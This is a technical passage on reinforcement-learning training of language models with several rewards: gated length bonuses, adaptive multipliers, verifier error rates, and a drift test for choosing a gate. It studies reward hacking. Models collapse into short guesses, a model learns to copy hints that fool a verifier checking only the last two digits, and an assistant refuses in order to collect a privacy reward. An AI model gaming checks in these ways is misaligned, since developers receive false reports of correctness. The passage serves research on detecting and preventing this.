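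### Rewarding brevity only on prompts the model solves

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two common datasets and found the mix of right and wrong answers that GRPO needs on only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other. They use the easy problems to teach brevity. If at least 75% of a group's answers are correct, each correct answer of length ℓ receives an extra reward of

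(average length of the correct answers − ℓ)/500

with a minimum of −0.5 and a maximum of 1. (The printed formula has the two lengths the other way round, which would reward longer answers, but Mu and colleagues' description and results fit this version.) An answer 500 tokens shorter than average gets the full bonus of 1, and one 250 tokens longer gets the full deduction of 0.5. A correct answer always totals at least 0.5 and a wrong one gets 0.

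The table shows how often a group of eight would qualify, which requires at least six correct answers.

| Solve rate on the prompt | Groups that qualify |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 70% | 55% |
| 90% | 96% |

The condition almost removes the pressure to write short answers on hard prompts. Wrong answers never earn the length reward, so the model also cannot exploit it by answering briefly but incorrectly. The remaining risk is on easy prompts, where shorter answers can be slightly less accurate. The threshold limits this loss because the length reward stops if too many short answers are wrong, but accuracy on a prompt that the model used to solve 99% of the time can fall by many percentage points before that happens.

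Mu and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, and compared the length reward with limiting the length of training responses. The table gives the results for a 4,096-token limit. The average covers four mathematics benchmarks, of which MATH-500 is the easiest.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 length |
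|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 62.83% | 6,057 | 87.28% | 3,043 |
| Limit only | 62.55% | 5,597 | 87.59% | 2,908 |
| Limit and length reward | 60.77% | 4,839 | 83.63% | 1,837 |

The length reward shortened responses by 20% compared with the original model and lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points on MATH-500 but only 0.4 points on the much harder AIME 2024, from 40.3% to 39.9%, as one would expect from a reward that acts mainly on easy prompts. With an 8,192-token limit, the method shortened responses by 26%, and Mu and colleagues describe the accuracy as close to the original model's.

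Training stopped after 400 steps because further training hurt performance. The chosen checkpoint had the shortest responses among those whose accuracy on 200 validation problems had fallen by at most one point. The good balance between response length and accuracy therefore depends partly on stopping at the right time.

The limit alone shortened responses by 8%, so the length reward did not cause the whole reduction. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises this as a problem for the whole field. Response length often rises and then falls during reinforcement learning, and a model trained with a short limit may learn to produce short outputs without any length reward.

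A related method, GRPO-λ, ranks prompts by the share of correct answers in their groups instead of using a fixed threshold. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), it applies a length penalty only to the top fraction λ of prompts. Its designers wanted to prevent the abrupt loss of accuracy, often early in training, that length penalties can cause under GRPO. Ranking alone gives weaker protection than a threshold, because some prompts are penalized even when the whole batch is very hard.

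### Constraints with an adapting multiplier

A constraint lets the developer set a target for the auxiliary quantity instead of a weight. For example, the goal might be to maximise correctness while at least half of the responses are short. The training algorithm uses C + νA, where ν is called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates ν after each batch:

ν_{t+1} = max(0, ν_t + α × (τ − a_t))

Here τ is the target share, a_t is the share of responses in the batch that earned the auxiliary reward, and α is a step size. The multiplier rises when a_t is below τ and falls when a_t is above it.

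Even an exact solution may be much less accurate, because it maximizes correctness only among policies that meet the brevity constraint. In the two-reward model with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the most accurate policy that is short half the time guesses on four-ninths of its responses and reaches 55% accuracy, compared with 91% for always attempting the problem.

Li and colleagues adapted this method from Moskovitz and colleagues and tested it with τ = 0.5, α = 0.05 and a starting multiplier of 0.5. They also tested Rubric Dropout, which leaves out the auxiliary reward for a random half of the groups and uses the equal-weight sum for the rest. The table shows accuracy on a single try.

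| Auxiliary reward | Model | Correctness only | Adapting multiplier | Rubric Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 31.0% | 12.7% | 16.6% |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 50.3% | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Negative answer | 1.7B | 31.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Negative answer | 4B | 50.3% | 3.5% | 48.8% |

The adapting multiplier led to collapse in all four cases. With the brevity reward, every response ended up short, although the target was 50%. That target was a poor fit for the negative-answer reward because only about 5% of the correct answers are negative, so a model that gives negative answers half the time must be wrong on at least about 45% of the problems. The trained models did much worse, giving negative answers 92% to 99.9% of the time.

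Once every response is short, the update rule lowers the multiplier by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per step, so it drops from 0.5 to zero in 20 steps. Li and colleagues report that it did reach zero about twenty steps after the auxiliary rate passed the target, and that the models didn't recover even though the rest of the run used correctness alone.

At that point the reward no longer favours guessing, but the model rarely does anything else. If one response in a thousand is still a genuine attempt, only about one in 125 groups of eight responses contains an attempt that the correctness reward can reinforce. In the other groups, training can only make lucky guesses more likely. Li and colleagues' theorem for the gated rule also covers training on correctness alone, so attempts eventually become dominant in the two-reward model, but this can be extremely slow when the policy starts out almost always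 guessing. In a run of 500 steps, setting the weight to zero came too late to matter.

The adapting multiplier worked better on the two Llama models with the 128-token brevity reward, keeping accuracy above 60% on both, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. However, both models collapsed under the reward for negative answers. Perhaps the models trained with the brevity reward were still reasoning when the multiplier reached zero, so training on correctness could build on that reasoning. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation.

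Rubric Dropout worked only for the 4B model with the reward for negative answers, the same case in which the fixed 0.9/0.1 sum had worked. Leaving out the auxiliary reward half the time halves the incentive to guess, but the weight still cancels in groups where every answer is wrong and the auxiliary reward is included.

Other versions put the constraint on the average number of tokens. One of the methods tested in *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, changes the weight on a length reward by

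0.01 × (average length − target)/target

after each step, starting from 1 and keeping it between 0 and 5. The update uses the average length because the length reward is flat for responses within the target and so carries no information about how far below it they are. This rule tightens faster than it loosens. If responses average five times the target, the weight rises by 0.04 per step and reaches 5 in 100 steps. But it can never fall by more than 0.01 per step, so it takes at least 500 steps to return to zero, and a model that has collapsed into guesses would keep getting the brevity reward all that time.

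*Leash* (2025) describes a multiplier that controlled length without such a collapse. With a target of 4,000 tokens, twenty times Li and colleagues' 200, the multiplier rose at first and the share of responses within the target increased sharply in about 100 steps. The average length then fell from about 9,000 tokens to below 3,000 and settled near 2,000, while the penalty faded. At that length the model is still reasoning at length, though this alone doesn't show that its accuracy held up.

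The average settled at half the limit because an upper limit gives the model no reason to use the remaining tokens. LCPO, which the 2024 survey also describes, puts a length budget into each prompt instead. Its exact-length version penalises a response equally for being too long or too short, so a bare template would also lose reward unless the budget was that short.

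## Which reward to trust, and what happens when the check is wrong

When only correct answers earn the bonus, a mistake by the verifier wrongly grants or withholds both the bonus and the correctness reward. The arithmetic for the gate so far assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

### A 5% error rate

A verifier can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Whether a decision is an error depends on the developer's goal. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance if the developer wants valid reasoning.

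Let f be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer and m the chance that it rejects a right one, and suppose the mistakes are random. With correctness as the only reward, a wrong answer gets f on average and a right one gets 1 − m. Subtracting the group mean removes the f that both averages share, so the mistakes only shrink the gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 1 − f − m. If f and m are both 5%, the gap is 0.90.

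Under the gated rule, f no longer cancels, because the gate multiplies it by a bonus that differs between responses. The table gives the average reward under C(1 + λA)/(1 + λ) with λ = 1.

| Response | Perfect verifier | 5% false acceptances | 5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, long | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Wrong, short | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Correct, long | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Correct, short | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

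Random false rejections multiply every average by 0.95, so the best policy stays the same. Random false acceptances give short wrong answers more than long wrong ones, which is what the gate was meant to prevent. If guesses are always short and wrong, and genuine attempts are long and succeed with probability p, guessing earns more on average when

p < λf/(1 − f)

With f = 5%, this threshold is 5.3% at λ = 1 and 21% at λ = 4. On the earlier prompt with a 10% solve rate, attempting the problem is still better at λ = 1, but guessing is better at λ = 4. The guarantee that the best policy keeps at least 1/(1 + λ) of the achievable accuracy no longer holds, because it assumed that wrong answers get a reward of exactly 0.

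GRPO weakens this effect. In a group of eight wrong answers, the verifier accepts exactly one answer 28% of the time. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it is short or long, so these groups add noise without favouring brevity. The bonus makes a difference only in the 6% of groups with two or more false acceptances.

A developer who knows both of the verifier's error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces the verifier's result with (result − f)/(1 − f − m), where f is the share of wrong answers it accepts and m is the share of right answers it rejects. In the paper's experiments, the verifier made these errors at random, with f at 10% and m at 20%. Qwen and Llama models trained with the correction scored close to models trained with a perfect verifier, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

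Those experiments used a single binary reward, but the correction also works with a gated reward if the developer applies it to the correctness score before adding the bonus. If the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones, an accepted answer counts as 1.056 and a rejected one as −0.056. Under C(1 + A), a short rejected answer then gets −0.11. On average, this penalty offsets the reward that short wrong answers gain when the checker accepts them by mistake.

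### Errors that follow a pattern

The correction assumes random mistakes, but real verifiers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies verifiers that consistently give the wrong reward to outputs with a certain property. Depending on the type of error, training was slower, stopped improving early or collapsed. The overall error rate doesn't distinguish these cases.

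Suppose that 5% of the model's wrong answers use a trick that the verifier always accepts. The error rate at the start is again 5%, but the model can learn to use the trick every time. Take a group of eight with one short answer that uses the trick, two long correct answers and five rejected ones:

| Response | GRPO advantage, correctness only | GRPO advantage, gated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trick, short | +1.29 | +2.12 |
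| Correct, long | +1.29 | +0.71 |
| Rejected | −0.77 | −0.71 |

If a trick passes the correctness check, training on correctness alone reinforces it as strongly as a correct answer. Adding the gated bonus makes that reinforcement three times as strong, because the trick earns the bonus too.

False rejections can follow a pattern too. Suppose 10% of the model's correct answers are short, and the verifier rejects half of these because the model leaves out the box around the answer. The overall false-rejection rate is 5%. With λ = 1, a short correct answer gets 0.5 on average, the same as a long one, so the bonus no longer encourages brevity. With a smaller λ, short correct answers earn less than long ones.

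Some checks don't use an answer key. Gupta and Joshi mention rewards that treat the majority answer among the model's own responses as correct. If such a check controlled the bonus, a model that always replied with the same short template would get the full reward on every prompt.

### A verifier that reads only the last two digits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which they could measure true correctness separately from the verifier's result. The model gets six digits, each 1 or 2, and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, the input 112121 becomes 212112211221. A response is correct only if all twelve digits are right, but the verifier checks only the last two. Each prompt also contains a hint with the right last two digits and at least one mistake in the first ten, so copying the hint passes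 the check with a wrong answer.

Before reinforcement learning, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on correct solutions and then added examples that copied the hint. They finished with 80 updates on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. The proportions were 30/30/40 for one starting checkpoint and 40/40/20 for the other. Each GRPO run then had 20 rounds and only 320 responses in total. The table gives averages over five runs on test prompts.

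| Starting mixture | Stage | Accepted | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30/30/40 | Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| 30/30/40 | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 40/40/20 | Before GRPO | 80.5% | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| 40/40/20 | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

At the end of training, the reward was almost perfect, but nearly every answer was wrong. Copied hints and correct answers earned the same reward, so the reward did not steer GRPO toward the correct ones. Moya and colleagues show with a simple three-response model that when two kinds of response earn the same reward, training widens the lead of the more common one. In both checkpoints, wrong answers that the check accepted were already more common than correct answers.

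The experiment therefore shows how training amplifies a trick the model already knows, but doesn't test whether a model would discover one. The starting point also matters. In a simulation with a much simpler policy, correctness fell from the beginning when half of the accepted responses were wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and was still rising at the end of the run when 10% were wrong.

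Moya and colleagues used no auxiliary reward. Adding a gated one could make the result worse or better, depending on which accepted responses earn it. If copying the hint gave shorter responses than working through the replacements, a brevity bonus with λ = 1 would give a copied hint a reward of 1 and a long correct solution a reward of 0.5. Copying would then earn more reward even for a model that always solves the task, and training on the average reward would lead to copying from any starting point. A bonus that copied hints rarely earn would have the opposite effect, much as the learned score did on the countdown task with a faulty checker.

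### Why the training record doesn't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from the training record alone whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Two tasks can have the same prompts, verifier and starting model, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training never uses the true labels, so both tasks produce the same responses, rewards and updates, and no monitoring program that uses only this record can tell them apart. Recording response lengths or speeds wouldn't help, because these depend on the responses and not on the true labels.

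The proof assumes that nothing outside the record is available. A developer who reads some of the responses and knows the task could notice that the model is copying hints. The main analysis also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer.

The remedy is to audit some accepted responses, checking whether they are truly correct, and to move the model away from the errors found. The method first adjusts this correction by removing the part that would change the overall acceptance rate. Starting from the 30/30/40 checkpoint, it reached 97.2% correctness with every accepted response audited and 95.2% with a random quarter audited, which took about 72 audits per run. A simpler version without the adjustment did just as well by the end (98.4% and 96.1%), but improved more slowly.

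The audits in this experiment were always right and cost nothing, because a program could compute the correct answer. With a gated bonus, the correction would also have to outweigh the extra reward given to wrong answers that the check accepts.

### Choosing the gate by drift

A developer usually knows which reward should act as the gate. Li and colleagues nevertheless propose a way to choose it automatically, which is the selection step in their Trust-Anchored Gating:

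1. For each reward, train a separate copy of the starting model on that reward alone for 300 GRPO steps.
2. Measure how far each copy has drifted from the starting model.
3. Choose the reward with the smallest drift as the gate, discard the copies, and begin the real training from the starting model.

Each of these short runs samples about 7.5% as many responses as a full run. The idea is that an easily exploited reward pushes the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, such as replying with a bare template.

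They measure drift with the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per token. They sample responses from the trained copy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under the copy than under the starting model, average these logarithms, and divide by the average response length. If a copy always writes one particular ten-token response that the starting model would write once in a million attempts, the divergence is ln(1,000,000) = 13.8, or 1.38 per token.

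The forward divergence instead uses samples from the starting model, which almost never contain the new behaviour. Suppose that half of a copy's responses now use a trick that the starting model used in one response per million, while the other half are unchanged. The forward divergence is at most ln 2 = 0.69, however rare the trick was. The reverse divergence is at least 6.2, or at least 9.7 if the starting model used the trick in one response per billion.

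The table shows the drift per token for the four auxiliary rewards in the experiments. The last two columns divide the drift from the auxiliary reward by the drift from correctness.

| Auxiliary reward | Model | Reverse drift, auxiliary | Reverse drift, correctness | Reverse ratio | Forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 tokens | 1.7B | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| Under 200 tokens | 4B | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
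| Negative answer | 1.7B | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Negative answer | 4B | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Under 60 ms | 1.7B | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Under 60 ms | 4B | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Under 3 ms | 1.7B | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Under 3 ms | 4B | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

The auxiliary reward caused 2.8 to 23 times as much reverse drift as correctness did in mathematics and 12 to 21 times as much in programming, so the method selected correctness every time. Using the forward divergence instead would have selected brevity for the 4B model.

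The smallest margin is less reliable than it looks. In mathematics, the correctness reward was the same in both settings, yet its measured drift on the 4B model was 1.01 in one and 0.52 in the other, probably because of variation between runs. The drift from the negative-answer reward is only 1.4 times the higher figure.

Dividing by length also matters more than the theory implies. Li and colleagues' argument for the reverse direction concerns whole responses. If responses in the short runs were about as long as those in the full runs, the brevity reward moved the 1.7B model by about 3.47 × 9 = 31 per response, and correctness by about 0.29 × 328 = 95. Without the division, the method would probably have chosen brevity as the gate.

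### When low drift is misleading

Drift measures how unusual the rewarded behaviour was for the starting model, so a bad behaviour that was already common produces little drift. In the two-reward model, training on a single reward moves the policy entirely to one action, and the drift, measured by reverse divergence, is −ln of that action's starting probability. If the model starts with 60% guesses and 10% attempts, the drift is 0.51 for the auxiliary reward and 2.30 for correctness, so the method chooses the auxiliary reward as the gate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method picks the right gate only if the auxiliary behaviour is rarer than the behaviour that correctness rewards.

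Li and colleagues didn't test a generous length limit, but one could cause the same mistake. The 7B DeepSeek model already kept 74% of its MATH responses within 4,000 tokens, so training on that limit alone might change it very little. If the limit became the gate, a long correct answer would get nothing and a short wrong one would get half the maximum reward. But a reward that the starting model often earns doesn't always lead to this mistake. Before training, 64% of the 1.7B Qwen model's programs already exited within 3 milliseconds, yet training on that reward alone caused 16 times as much drift as training on correctness did. Perhaps many different programs exit that quickly, and training narrowed them to a few.

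Low drift also doesn't show that the verifier is correct. In Moya and colleagues' task, the starting model already copied the hint in many of its responses, so training on the faulty check mostly strengthened an existing behaviour. The check could therefore seem trustworthy by a drift measurement, even though training on it ended in 2.2% correctness. Li and colleagues acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee agreement with what the developer wants.

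A good reward can also cause a lot of drift if the model has much to learn. On mathematics, the 4B model gained more accuracy from correctness-only training than the 1.7B model, and its correctness drift was about three times as high. With only two models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the method may be less reliable when a model has more to gain from training.

### Two rewards that matter equally

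Li and colleagues assume that one reward is primary, but some tasks have two primary rewards. For example, a pharmacy's assistant must answer a customer's question correctly and must not reveal another customer's records. The table shows the reward for each outcome, with λ = 1 for the gated rules.

| Response | Correctness as gate | Privacy as gate | Sum | Strict product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reveals records | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
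| Wrong, keeps records private | 0 | ½ | 1 | 0 |
| Correct and private | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The assistant gets half the maximum reward for a correct answer that exposes someone's records if correctness is the gate, and for refusing to answer if privacy is the gate. The drift method would choose one of the two rewards because one drift is always the smallest, but this wouldn't be evidence that the chosen reward matters more. The sum treats the two rewards equally, but refusing is easier than answering correctly, so Li and colleagues' theorem about equal weights suggests that training would move towards refusals.

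The strict product matches this goal best but, as with the minimum rule, the model learns nothing from a group of answers unless at least one is both correct and private. If the starting model gives such an answer 20% of the time, 83% of groups of eight contain at least one, compared with only 8% of groups if it does so 1% of the time. A developer could therefore first fine-tune the model on good examples until such answers are common, then train it on the product. Li and colleagues leave tasks with several primary rewards to future work.
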